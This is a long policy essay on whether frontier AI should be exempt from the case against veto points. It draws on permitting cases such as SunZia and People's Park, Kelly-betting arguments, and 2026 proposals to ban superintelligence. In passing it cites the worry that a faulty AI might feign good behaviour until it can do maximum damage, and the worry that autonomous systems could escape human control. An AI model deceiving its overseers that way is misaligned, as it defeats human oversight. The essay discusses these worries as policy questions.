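# Should frontier AI be an exception to the case for building first? Irreversible harm, catastrophic risk and the limits of the argument against veto points

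## The case against veto points, and the harms it had in view

Build-first reasoning is the presumption that a project, such as a block of flats, a power line or a nuclear plant, should go ahead unless its opponents show good cause to stop it. It rests on the claim that delay is expensive and that people easily overlook the expense. Its supporters come from both the left and the right of American politics, and they mostly criticise veto points, the stages at which a person, a court or an agency can block or delay a project. Many of them nevertheless want precaution for the most capable AI systems because they think the harms there are of a different kind. To judge that argument, we need to know which harms the critics of veto points had in mind.

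### Vetocracy

Most of these critics use the word "vetocracy", which comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he defined it as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely hard for an electoral majority to reach a collective decision. He compared the British and American budget processes. In Britain, the Treasury drafts the budget under the Cabinet's instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. In the United States, the budget spends months in congressional committees, and each committee gives lobbyists another place to intervene.

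Fukuyama blamed the courts as much as Congress. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws, but it left much of the enforcement to private lawsuits and let more people bring them. Such suits rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. His example, taken from the legal scholar Robert Kagan, is the port of Oakland, California, which planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for a new class of larger container ships. Several federal agencies and their state counterparts had to approve the work, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate.

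Fukuyama still saw a need for regulation, writing that it often serves important ends that markets neglect. In a later essay, *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, he defined vetocracy as "rule by veto" and listed corporations, labour unions, homeowners and non-profit organisations as holders of vetoes. He pointed out that progressives who want lower carbon emissions have added procedural barriers to the transmission lines that would help reduce them. He proposed reducing the number of veto points and giving the authority to officials whom the public can hold to account.

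The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes vetocracy from red tape in its essay *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*. The essay extends the term to federal agencies, state legislatures and town councils, and uses it to mean the needless delay that arises when people can stop a good project at many points. On this view, a rule that regulates conduct needs to be judged on its own merits. One can therefore object to veto points and still accept strict safety rules for AI.

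The best-known recent version of the argument is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They address fellow liberals and complain that rules liberals wrote to solve the problems of the 1970s now obstruct the housing, clean energy and public transport that liberals want today. Klein had already borrowed Fukuyama's word "vetocracy" in an article for Vox, excerpted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*. He wrote in the Vox article that the institutions through which Americans build have become "biased against action rather than toward it" at every level of government.

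### How reasonable objections add up

If a developer proposes an apartment block on a street of thirty houses, the households there will have to put up with dust, shade and competition for parking, so each has enough at stake to spend an evening at a public hearing. The two hundred people who would live in the block don't know that they would. Some live in another city and some are still at school. Nobody invites them to the hearing, and even if someone did, each would have only a slim chance of getting a flat.

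Fukuyama took the general form of this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot to lose organise easily, while large groups whose members each lose a little do not. The people who turn up to an open process therefore tend to come from the small groups. This bias can arise without bad faith, because the neighbours who turn up face real losses.

The number of approvals a project needs can matter more than the strictness of any one of them. Suppose a project needs ten, and each body says yes nine times in ten. If they decide independently, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In practice, agencies' decisions are correlated, since a terrible project will tend to fail everywhere and a good one to pass everywhere, and developers usually revise a plan before they abandon it. So much of the effect is delay. Ten six-month reviews, one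 after another, take five years, even if each seems reasonable on its own.

The loss from those years of delay is simple to calculate. Economists discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, pushing a project's whole timetable back by ten years multiplies its net value by 1/1.05¹⁰, or 0.61, a loss of 39 per cent. At 3 per cent the loss is 26 per cent. No agency's budget includes this loss, and most of the people who bear it never learn of it. Officials risk a lawsuit if they approve a harmful project, but seldom if they ask for another year of study. Fukuyama reports that the Environmental Protection Agency responded to the Oakland lawsuits by becoming passive, as one would expect given that risk.

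By the same formula, a ten-year delay is a gain if the project would do more harm than good. Build-first reasoning therefore depends on the belief that most projects now stuck would do more good than harm.

### Student housing in Berkeley

In 2021 the University of California approved a plan to house about 1,100 students and more than 100 formerly homeless people on People's Park, which is near its Berkeley campus and known for the protests of 1969. Two local groups sued under California's environmental review law, arguing that the university should have studied other sites and had ignored the noise its students would make. They also wanted to preserve the park for its open space and history.

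In February 2023 a state appeals court agreed with the project's opponents about the alternative sites and about the noise, including noise from student parties. The legislature settled the noise question that September with a statute under which noise from a building's residents no longer counts as an environmental effect. The state's Supreme Court ruled for the university in June 2024, nearly three years after the project was approved.

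### The SunZia transmission line

SunZia carries wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona, and about two-thirds of the electricity goes on to California. According to Reuters' *Biggest ever U.S. clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades*, the 550-mile line and its 3,650-megawatt wind farm cost $11 billion and can supply about a million homes. Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval* traces the first plans to 2006. *Pattern Energy launches SunZia energy project in US* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that the project fully launched in June 2026.

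The most detailed chronology, *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, comes from the office of Senator Heinrich, a supporter of the line. Federal permitting began in 2009. In May 2011 the Defense Department accepted the Bureau of Land Management's preferred route, on condition that part of it moved north. White Sands Missile Range, a testing ground in New Mexico, kept arguing for other routes, and in May 2012 the department reversed its position and sided with the range. The Bureau finished its environmental impact statement, the longest form of federal environmental review, in June 2013. A compromise in May 2014 put five miles of the line underground, and federal approval followed in January 2015.

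New Mexico's utility regulator then dismissed the state application because it was too vague about the line's location. (Heinrich's office dates this to 2017, but the newspaper report it links to is from September 2018.) The developer redrew part of the route, partly to avoid the missile range, and in 2020 asked the Bureau to amend its permit, which required a second impact statement. The Bureau of Land Management's *SunZia Frequently Asked Questions for Record of Decision Notice of Availability* (2023) records nine letters of protest against that statement. The Bureau found valid issues in three of them and denied all three. Approval came in May 2023, after some fourteen years of permitting. Construction started that September and took less than three years.

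One dispute over the SunZia line continued after the permits were issued. In 2024 the Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups sued over the San Pedro Valley in southern Arizona. Bryan's *Appeals court revives challenge to $10B SunZia energy transmission project* reports their argument that the Interior Department had failed to consult the tribes properly about designating the valley as a historic property. A lower court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it on 27 May 2025. According to the summary on Law360's *Tohono O'odham Nation, et al. v. United States Department of the Interior*, the appeals court found it plausible that the government had authorised construction before properly identifying the historic sites. The line went into service thirteen months after that ruling.

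The objections in the three cases were these:

| Project | Harm that objectors raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland harbour | Disposal of toxic dredged mud | Repeated new plans, with a final one in 1994 |
| People's Park | Noise; loss of open space and of a historic site; no study of other sites | A new statute in 2023 and a ruling for the university in 2024 |
| SunZia | Interference with missile tests | Five miles of buried line, later a different route |
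| SunZia | Danger to sandhill cranes; damage to wildlife habitat | A route along existing power lines, illumination to make the line visible to birds, and a gift of farmland and water rights to a refuge |
| SunZia | Damage to cultural and historic sites in the San Pedro Valley | A lawsuit, which an appeals court revived in 2025 |

Nearly all of these harms are local, and people understood them well enough to argue about them in detail. Not all of them are reversible, though. Engineers could address several by moving or burying a wire, but in the San Pedro Valley, rerouting the line would not restore an archaeological site that had already been bulldozed. A historic park is likewise lost once a dormitory is built on it.

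### How long the reviews take

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. These actions can include issuing permits for private projects. The latest official figures come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law. Impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the formal notice of intent to the final document, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies completed 41 per cent of the 2024 statements within two years, the deadline Congress set in 2023. Of 1,903 statements between 2010 and 2024, fifteen took between thirteen and fourteen years.

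The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of the council's own regulations under the act, though the act itself remains.

These numbers are less dramatic than the usual complaint suggests. They also describe a minority of cases, since the council estimates that about 99 per cent of reviews take one of two lighter forms. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined some 32,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that 91 per cent went through the lightest form, which takes days or weeks. It adds that financing, agency staffing and supply chains also delay projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is sceptical of permitting reform, says that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay.

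That objection is fair against anyone who blames a single statute, but it is weaker against the argument about veto points, as the SunZia project illustrates. The first impact statement took about four years. The Interior Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Advances SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* puts the second review, up to the final decision, at under two. Together the reviews took roughly six of the seventeen years between the start of permitting and the launch, and construction took nearly three more. A good part of the rest went to the dispute with the missile range, the state regulator's dismissal and the new route, none of which appears in the review statistics. Heinrich said that final approval should take five or six years, not seventeen, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Σε λειτουργία το μεγαλύτερο έργο καθαρής ενέργειας στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek version of the Reuters story.

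The council's averages also leave out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled, and no dataset of reviews can include projects that nobody proposed because the process looked hopeless. Zapatka and Landau, however, found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a heavier review. The 91 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about big transmission lines, but it does suggest that agencies sort projects roughly as the law intended.

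### What precaution towards AI could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years. The term excludes data centres, which raise the familiar questions about noise, water and power.

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can later undo without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. The extinction of a species is irreversible, whereas a badly placed pylon can be moved, though moving it is expensive. Whether harm is irreversible doesn't depend on its size. Felling an old tree does small but irreversible harm, while economies recover even from deep recessions, which do enormous harm. A catastrophic tail risk is a small or unknown probability of an outcome so bad that it can dominate the decision. For instance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million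 deaths amounts to ten thousand expected deaths, and a decision-maker who rounds the chance down to zero leaves out the largest expected harm.

People who say such risks make frontier AI an exception to the case for building first may have very different policies in mind. The mildest is a disclosure rule, which requires a developer to publish what it knows about a model's dangers or report it to the government. A testing requirement obliges the developer to look for those dangers, or let outsiders look, but a bad result doesn't stop the developer unless the rule attaches a consequence to it. Licensing creates a full veto point, because the developer may not train or release a model until an agency approves it. A ban forbids models above some level of capability, with no process for seeking approval.

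Under the American Enterprise Institute essay's distinction, the milder measures are rules about conduct, so a supporter of building first could accept them without making an exception for frontier AI. They would need to make an exception to accept a licence requirement or a ban.

On paper, the National Environmental Policy Act is mild. It requires an agency to study the effects of its action and publish the findings, and the Bureau of Land Management tells the public that an impact statement "is not a decision document". But the act became a source of vetoes because opponents could challenge the study in court as inadequate, and a project can stall while the agency redoes it. A disclosure law for AI could also become a source of vetoes, depending on who may sue under it and whether a model's release has to wait for the judgment.

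## The case for treating frontier AI as an exception

The argument for the exception has three premises:

1. Build-first reasoning is sound where the possible harms are bounded, understood and recoverable.
2. The worst harms that frontier AI could do are none of these.
3. Where the possible harms are none of these, the presumption in favour of building lapses.

The conclusion is only that the developer of a frontier AI system can't rely on the presumption. A presumption settles cases in which neither side has proved much. Without it, people have to weigh the benefits against the dangers, and that comparison could still favour building. Anyone who wants a licence requirement or a ban must also show, for example, that the dangers outweigh the benefits or that the developer has to prove the system safe.

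The first and third premises also don't cover a harm that is bounded and well understood but irreversible, as bulldozing an archaeological site in the San Pedro Valley would be. A person who supports the SunZia line anyway must think that irreversibility alone doesn't defeat the presumption, so the exception for AI must also depend on the size of the harm or on our ignorance of it.

The second premise covers only the worst harms. People can find and correct the damage done by a chatbot that spreads misinformation or a lender's algorithm that discriminates, so a supporter of the exception can leave such cases to the ordinary presumption in favor of building first.

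### What a good record proves

Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who has argued for years that American cities should allow more housing, mainly questions how far the first premise holds. On his site Slow Boring, he attacked what he calls the techno-optimist's fallacy, the inference that because technology has improved human life enormously, each new technology must be good. He had doubted that anyone believed this until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Yglesias's counterexamples include crack, cigarettes and the recent leap in fentanyl manufacturers' productivity. He agrees that the campaign against nuclear power did great damage, but says that nuclear power still needs some regulation.

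These examples refute a universal claim, which few defenders of building first need. Most people can think of justified lies but still presume that lying is wrong, because they want strong evidence before they tell one. A commenter on the Slow Boring post defended techno-optimists by saying that they don't think all progress is good, but they distrust activists and officials to decide which progress to allow. The fentanyl example doesn't rebut that defense, and we can't learn much about AI from it either. Yglesias says he isn't qualified to judge whether the AI companies are really developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but he doesn't dismiss the possibility. He says we would be excited but also scared if we heard that technologically advanced aliens were landing tomorrow.

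One can put his point about evidence more strongly than he does. Technology's good record comes from inventions whose failures people survived and learned from, so it is a poor guide to an invention whose failure might leave no survivors.

In another post, Yglesias says that most AI optimists are really sceptics about superintelligence, and are having the same argument they had about crypto and social media. Such a sceptic can accept the first and third premises and deny only the second.

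Others object to different parts of the argument. In September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Roundup #88*, listed five groups that oppose slowing AI down. The progressives on his list, who spent years saying that AI doesn't work, reject the second premise. The libertarians and techno-optimists who object on principle to regulating technological progress reject the third. The Trump administration, investors and people who fear that China will take the lead needn't reject any of them. They think the disadvantages of a slowdown would be too great, which is a claim about how to weigh its benefits and harms once the presumption has gone.

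Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rely almost entirely on the second premise, particularly on whose lives are at stake. *Are you anti-technology?*, a reply to critics on the book's website, distinguishes gambling your own life from gambling the lives of your customers, bystanders or the whole species. Soares and Yudkowsky would let informed volunteers take mad risks. They support nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They even applaud London's coal-fired industrialisation, although they say the smoke gave many people lung cancer.

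The Londoners who died of it hadn't agreed to the risk and didn't recover. So for Soares and Yudkowsky, neither a lack of consent nor the deaths of bystanders is enough to condemn a technology, provided that society recovers and ends up better off. "Recoverable" in the first premise must therefore mean that society as a whole can recover, even if some people don't. They also say that the odds of the AI gamble are awful because the field is so immature. They need that claim as well as the one about scope, since a gamble with the whole species has the same scope whether the chance of losing is nine in ten or one in a billion.

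### Kelly betting

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered a mathematical argument for the third premise in his essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization". He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had pointed out that the opponents of nuclear power felt certain they were saving the world and turned out to be wrong. Alexander agrees about nuclear power, and he thinks the same of the reviews that hold up housing and the ethics boards that hold up medical research.

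Alexander's first reply is that we can consider the particular case. If Osama bin Laden opened a supervirus laboratory, the good record of science would not justify it. Alexander says other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. But he worries that opponents of every technology have some story about why that technology is special. So he looks for an argument closer to his true objection, and finds it in the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers that John Kelly published in 1956.

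A gambler has $1,000 and may bet once a day on the toss of a coin, double or nothing. He guesses right 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar he stakes becomes $1.50 on average. To maximise his expected wealth, he should stake everything every time. After five tosses his expected wealth is then $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or $7,594. But the chance that he wins all five tosses and has $32,000 is only 0.75⁵, or 23.7 per cent. The other 76.3 per cent of the time he loses everything and can't bet again.

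Kelly's rule picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of what he has, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Since he wins three tosses in four, the logarithm of his wealth grows on average, per toss, by

0.75 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*).

This is greatest where 0.75/(1 + *f*) = 0.25/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.5. For any double-or-nothing bet, the answer is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a gambler always stakes half his wealth, it will grow by about 14 per cent a toss in the long run, and no losing streak can take all of it.

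| Stake on each toss | Expected wealth after five tosses | Chance of having nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $7,594 | 76.3% |
| Half | $3,052 | None |
| $1 | $1,002.50 | None |

Alexander warns his readers that he is bad at maths, and a few of his figures are slightly off, though not in ways that affect the argument. He rounds $7,594 to $7,500. For the gambler who stakes a dollar a day he gives $1,008 instead of $1,002.50, apparently because he let the one dollar compound and then added the result to the original thousand. He also overstates the chance of ruin after fifty all-in tosses, writing it with at least eight nines. The correct chance is 99.99994 per cent, so about one gambler in 1.8 million still has money. That gambler has more than a quintillion dollars, which brings the average over all the gamblers to some $640 billion.

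Alexander argues that you shouldn't bet everything at once, even on a very good bet. He thinks science and technology are a very good bet. Society mostly recovered from losses such as leaded petrol and thalidomide, and it should go on betting. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything at once.

He illustrates the difference by imagining that humanity tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If all ten are like nuclear power, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in abundance. If all ten are like AI, a single bad outcome kills everyone, so the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

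Keeping the odds the same is a fair way to show how much the size of the stake matters, but the alarming number depends heavily on those odds. If each of the ten bets carried a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 35 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent, and humanity could take 68 such bets before its chance of survival fell below a half.

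### The missing threshold

Kelly's rule is much stricter than Alexander wants it to be. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bet with any chance of total ruin scores minus infinity, however small the chance and however large the prize. Even if the gambler guesses right 999,999 times in a million, under the rule he stakes only 99.9998 per cent of his $1,000 and keeps back a fifth of a cent. A civilisation that builds a possibly lethal technology cannot keep anything back, so the rule would forbid it to build anything with the slightest chance of causing extinction.

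Alexander doesn't accept that conclusion. He says on Astral Codex Ten that every technology has some chance of destroying the world. The first vaccination, he says, could have produced a pathogen that killed everybody. He puts the chance, for illustration, at 0.000000001 per cent, or one in a hundred billion, and thinks the risk was worth taking. So he must have a threshold somewhere between one in a hundred billion and the even odds of his ten bets. He can't use Kelly's rule to find it, because the rule gives both risks the same score.

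The case for an exception then depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A sceptic about superintelligence might say one in a billion. AI is a terrible gamble by almost any standard if Hinton is right, but if the sceptic is right, it is an acceptable risk, like vaccination. Alexander wanted an argument that didn't rest on a story about why AI is special, but he needs that story to choose between these estimates, because he can't derive the probability from the mathematics of betting.

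Another problem with the casino analogy is that humanity has no option as safe as the gambler's choice to stay at home and keep his $1,000. Pandemics and wars could also end humanity, and Alexander himself imagines a world without AI lasting only "until we die of something else a century or two later". If every option carries some risk of ruin, every option scores minus infinity under Kelly's rule, so the rule can't choose between them.

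The obvious fix is to choose the option with the lowest total risk of ruin, which might be building advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year from other causes. Over a century that adds up to 9.5 per cent. Now suppose building advanced AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 per cent and afterwards halves the yearly risk, perhaps through better vaccines. The total over the century falls to 5.8 per cent. If the one-off risk were 10 per cent, the total would be over 14 per cent, and building would be the worse choice.

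The essay does rebut one common defence of AI, which relies only on the claim that its benefits will probably be enormous. A gamble that risks everything can also have a high average payoff. A person can believe that AI will probably be the best technology ever invented and still think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far too high.

### The calls for a ban in 2026

The strong version of the exception is that governments should halt or ban the development of the most capable systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argued for this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026. He says that all existing international security arrangements rest on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, whereas superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives. He thinks that AI capabilities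 are growing much faster than research into alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and that companies are making things worse by removing people from AI development. He sees no technical solution in prospect, so he concludes that only an international ban will do.

Legislators took up the idea on September 3, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a social media summary quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause all AI development in the United States, outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and send violators to prison for twenty years. Five days later, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence (Miotti, *Superintelligent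 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). In November, according to Common Dreams, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

James Pethokoukis (2026) complained in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* that such calls also came from people who want fewer veto points. He works at the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that published the essay on vetocracy. The abundance movement is the loose coalition around Klein and Thompson's book and the campaigns for housing, clean energy and more capable government. Pethokoukis thought calls for a permanent ban were inevitable because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption that come with technological growth.

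That is a claim about temperament, and it doesn't address the reasons supporters of a ban give. The best-known proposals also came from outside the abundance movement. Miotti campaigns on AI, and Sanders and Casar belong to the American left, as do many of the movement's critics.

There is plenty of enthusiasm for AI inside the abundance movement. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, described Soares and Yudkowsky's book in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* as an extreme proposal that would effectively outlaw promising progress. In Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028*, a producer of the movement's annual conference lists "constructing the Machine God", perhaps half in jest, with solving the housing crisis and quadrupling the energy supply as things that will require a change in public attitudes. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang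 Has a Big AI Problem* complains that a pro-AI undercurrent has run through abundance thinking since before 2022. Its main example is a new group friendly to the abundance agenda whose head had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle. The exception for frontier AI therefore looks more like the position of particular writers than the policy of the movement.

Supporters of strong measures disagree about whether waiting would help. Marcus says we may need a pause, possibly for a number of years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Miotti thinks merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. A permanent ban would forfeit the benefits of such systems if a few years of research could make them controllable, while a pause would only postpone the disaster if no amount of research could. Miotti claims that no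 solution is in sight, not that none will ever come, and that claim by itself supports a pause until someone finds one.

Miotti also says that a ban on superintelligence would spare the rest of AI, which he considers vital for defence and science. He defines superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A company planning its next model would say that the definition didn't apply, and nobody could be sure before the model existed. A workable ban would therefore need a measurable proxy for superintelligence, which would also cover some harmless systems. If the summary Marcus quotes is right, the American bill's pause would stop far more than superintelligence.

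A halt would be expensive, though perhaps less so than the current scale of investment suggests. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. This addresses the worry that a halt would cause a slump, but not the usual objection about what is lost through delay.

### Narrow rules for a few dangers

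One can reject the idea of runaway superintelligence and still want some regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, treats the scenario as a staple of science fiction but agrees that advanced AI deserves a thoughtful regulatory framework. The limited version of the exception is roughly such a framework, with rules aimed at a few extreme dangers.

Dean Ball holds an unusually pure form of the limited version. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes nearly all regulation of AI, including rules about algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing and misinformation. He would deregulate the physical world much further than permitting reform does, so that robots and self-driving cars can spread. He doubts that AI will kill everyone, and he opposes pauses and bans. He wants the state to manage only catastrophic risk, by which he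 means extreme damage that people do by misusing advanced AI, for example in a cyberattack on hospitals, banks or power plants. He expects biological weapons to become a problem soon too.

Ball gives four reasons for treating frontier AI as an exception. The first two are that catastrophes are very bad and that defending the nation against them is a large part of why we have a state. The third is that an AI company may not be able to pay for the damage its model is used to cause. If an attacker used a model from the AI company Anthropic to do $5 trillion of damage, a court could recover at most 16 per cent of the loss before bankrupting the company, which Ball values at $800 billion.

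A safety measure that lowers the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion to society but at most $8 billion to the company, even if the company were certain to lose in court. If the measure cost $20 billion, the company would have no financial reason to pay for it, although society would gain a net $30 billion.

This is a good argument for regulation, but it has little to do with irreversibility, since a rich country could eventually recover from a $5 trillion loss. The argument also applies to any business that could do more damage than it is worth, such as a small chemical firm beside a large town. Ball's exception doesn't need the second premise in its full form. That makes the exception easier for a sceptic to accept, but it also means the exception doesn't support a ban.

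His fourth reason, which he says may be the most important, is that the state will step in whatever libertarians say. Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional that once security agencies realize AI models can serve as weapons, they will try to control the technology and keep it from the public. He regards a state monopoly on advanced AI as the worst outcome. He accuses many libertarians of playing down the risks to keep the government away, which he thinks will delay intervention a little at best. He would rather define the state's role early and narrowly, with private institutions standing between the government and the AI companies. He describes this with a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". The history of the SunZia permits may be a reason to worry more about such interference than Ball does.

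Samuel Hammond, an economist, reached a similar position in 2024 by reasoning from uncertainty. He thinks one can favour speed in housing, transport and medicine and still worry about where AI is going. In his view, building AI that matches human abilities across the board carries unique risks, so the second premise matters more to him than to Ball. He also thinks most proposals to regulate AI are premature, and would combine a few targeted rules with broad deregulation elsewhere. The rules would require companies to test models that cost more than $100 million to train and to disclose the results.

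Hammond's case for these rules doesn't depend on superintelligence being near. He argues that if nobody knows how near it is, it is prudent for the government to be able to see what the leading companies are building, and that testing costs little compared with training. A doubtful premise can support an inexpensive precaution, but it is much weaker support for a ban, because a mistaken ban would do far more harm than a mistaken disclosure rule.

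As a California state senator representing San Francisco, Scott Wiener wrote both bills to get more housing built and the state's two best-known bills on AI safety. When asked on the podcast *Scaling Laws* why he had turned to AI after housing and transit, he said that people he trusted at AI companies and start-ups had invited him to a series of dinners, where they described the technology's promise and its dangers (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). They were worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the companies.

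Wiener's answer was about enforcement and didn't mention irreversible harm. He told Frazier and colleagues that the heads of the major AI companies had promised Congress, the White House and a meeting in Seoul that they would test their models for safety, then objected when he tried to write the promise into law. The governor vetoed his first bill, which would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped the tests and something bad happened. The second, which became law in 2025, mainly requires developers to disclose their safety policies and gives no agency the power to stop a model. Wiener stresses that it doesn't tell developers what those policies must be.

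## The case for applying build-first reasoning to AI as well

People who want AI treated like housing or power lines can answer the argument for an exception in two ways. They can deny that frontier AI could cause an irreversible global catastrophe, which is a dispute about the technology and doesn't require them to mention veto points. Or they can accept that it might, but deny that precaution follows. Only the second answer addresses the argument directly, though many writers give some of both.

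### Paralysis by procedure

The fullest attempt to carry the abundance argument over to AI comes from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*, an essay he wrote in 2025 while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. (On the centre-right, AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026) also welcomed the book's diagnosis for technology policy, with reservations about its prescriptions.)

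Frazier thinks procedure fails in several ways besides letting homeowners dominate zoning hearings. Governments take on more oversight than they can staff, as California did when it created a privacy agency that has struggled to do its job. Even a process that works as designed uses up money and expertise that could have gone into what people wanted. And some developers never apply because the process is unpredictable.

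Frazier sees the same pattern starting in three state measures. New York's RAISE Act, then pending, proposed audits of AI developers. Colorado's AI Act imposed extensive reporting duties, and Vermont had considered a new agency to oversee AI. He accepts that each might look prudent by itself, but he wants policymakers to strongly presume that such rules will add up to "procedure-induced paralysis", in which start-ups and public-interest projects give up, move away or sell themselves to larger firms that can afford the lawyers. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

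Frazier doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, but his argument can be extended to answer the case for an exception. Even if frontier AI is very dangerous, that is no reason to adopt a procedure that won't reduce the danger. An agency that couldn't hire enough experts to judge a new model might delay it for a year without learning anything about its risks.

That is a serious objection to a badly staffed licensing office, but it is less persuasive against the exception as a whole, partly because one of its examples, Colorado's law, is mainly about algorithms that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Dean Ball, who wants the state to manage catastrophic risk, also opposes rules of that kind. Much of the harm Frazier predicts comes from having fifty sets of rules, which is why he wants a federal framework. With one federal body, a developer wouldn't face many separate approvals.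 A rule covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, like the one Samuel Hammond proposed, would exempt nearly all start-ups.

Frazier's alternative to procedure is also hard to apply to the worst harms. He would have the law set measurable safety outcomes and let companies decide how to reach them. This works well for factory noise, because an inspector can measure the noise and fine the owner. But a regulator can't wait for a pandemic to find out whether a model will help someone start one, so it would have to choose something to measure before release. That makes the outcome standard a testing requirement, and if a bad result blocks the release, the requirement becomes a veto point.

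In a housing dispute, the neighbours are organised and the future tenants are absent. With frontier AI, by contrast, the organised parties include some of the richest companies in the world, while the people who might die in a catastrophe, like the future tenants, don't know who they are. Mancur Olson's reasoning about small and large groups therefore predicts too little precaution about catastrophic risk, at least until the public gets frightened.

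AI has not suffered the kind of shortage that led people to write books about housing. Jerusalem Demsas, a journalist who supports the abundance movement, wrote that developers "are actually not having much trouble building data centers". The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the movement, quotes this passage against her. That could change, because people who live near data centres can organise against them. But their complaints are about power and water, and addressing those wouldn't make AI models safer.

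### What delay would cost

The reply to Andrea Miotti in Persuasion argues that the usual warnings become much more plausible if you replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help researchers develop a universal vaccine. It might also help with asteroids, climate change or a collapse of food supplies. A ban could therefore block the tools we need to protect ourselves.

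The Persuasion essay denies that AI is likely to take over and wipe people out. The argument against delay doesn't depend on that denial, since one can accept the danger and still worry about what people would lose through delay. The essay also leaves more room for veto points than its tone suggests, since it says governments should build up the expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems.

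James Pethokoukis (2026) makes the economic case in his newsletter article *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*. He blames two decades of slow growth for much of America's populism. When the economy hardly grows, people come to believe that anyone else's gain must be their loss. He dreads another decade or two of this, and he thinks advanced AI could speed up growth even if it never surpasses human intelligence.

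The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. Suppose new frontier models would add half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, leaving output permanently 5.1 per cent higher. With no other growth and no discounting of the future, a two-year halt would make the economy reach that level two years late. The total loss would be two years' worth of the eventual gain, which is about $3.1 trillion, or $9,000 for each American.

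| Extra growth each year for ten years | Eventual gain in yearly output | Loss from a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 0.5 percentage points | $1.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 1.5 percentage points | $4.8 trillion | $9.6 trillion |

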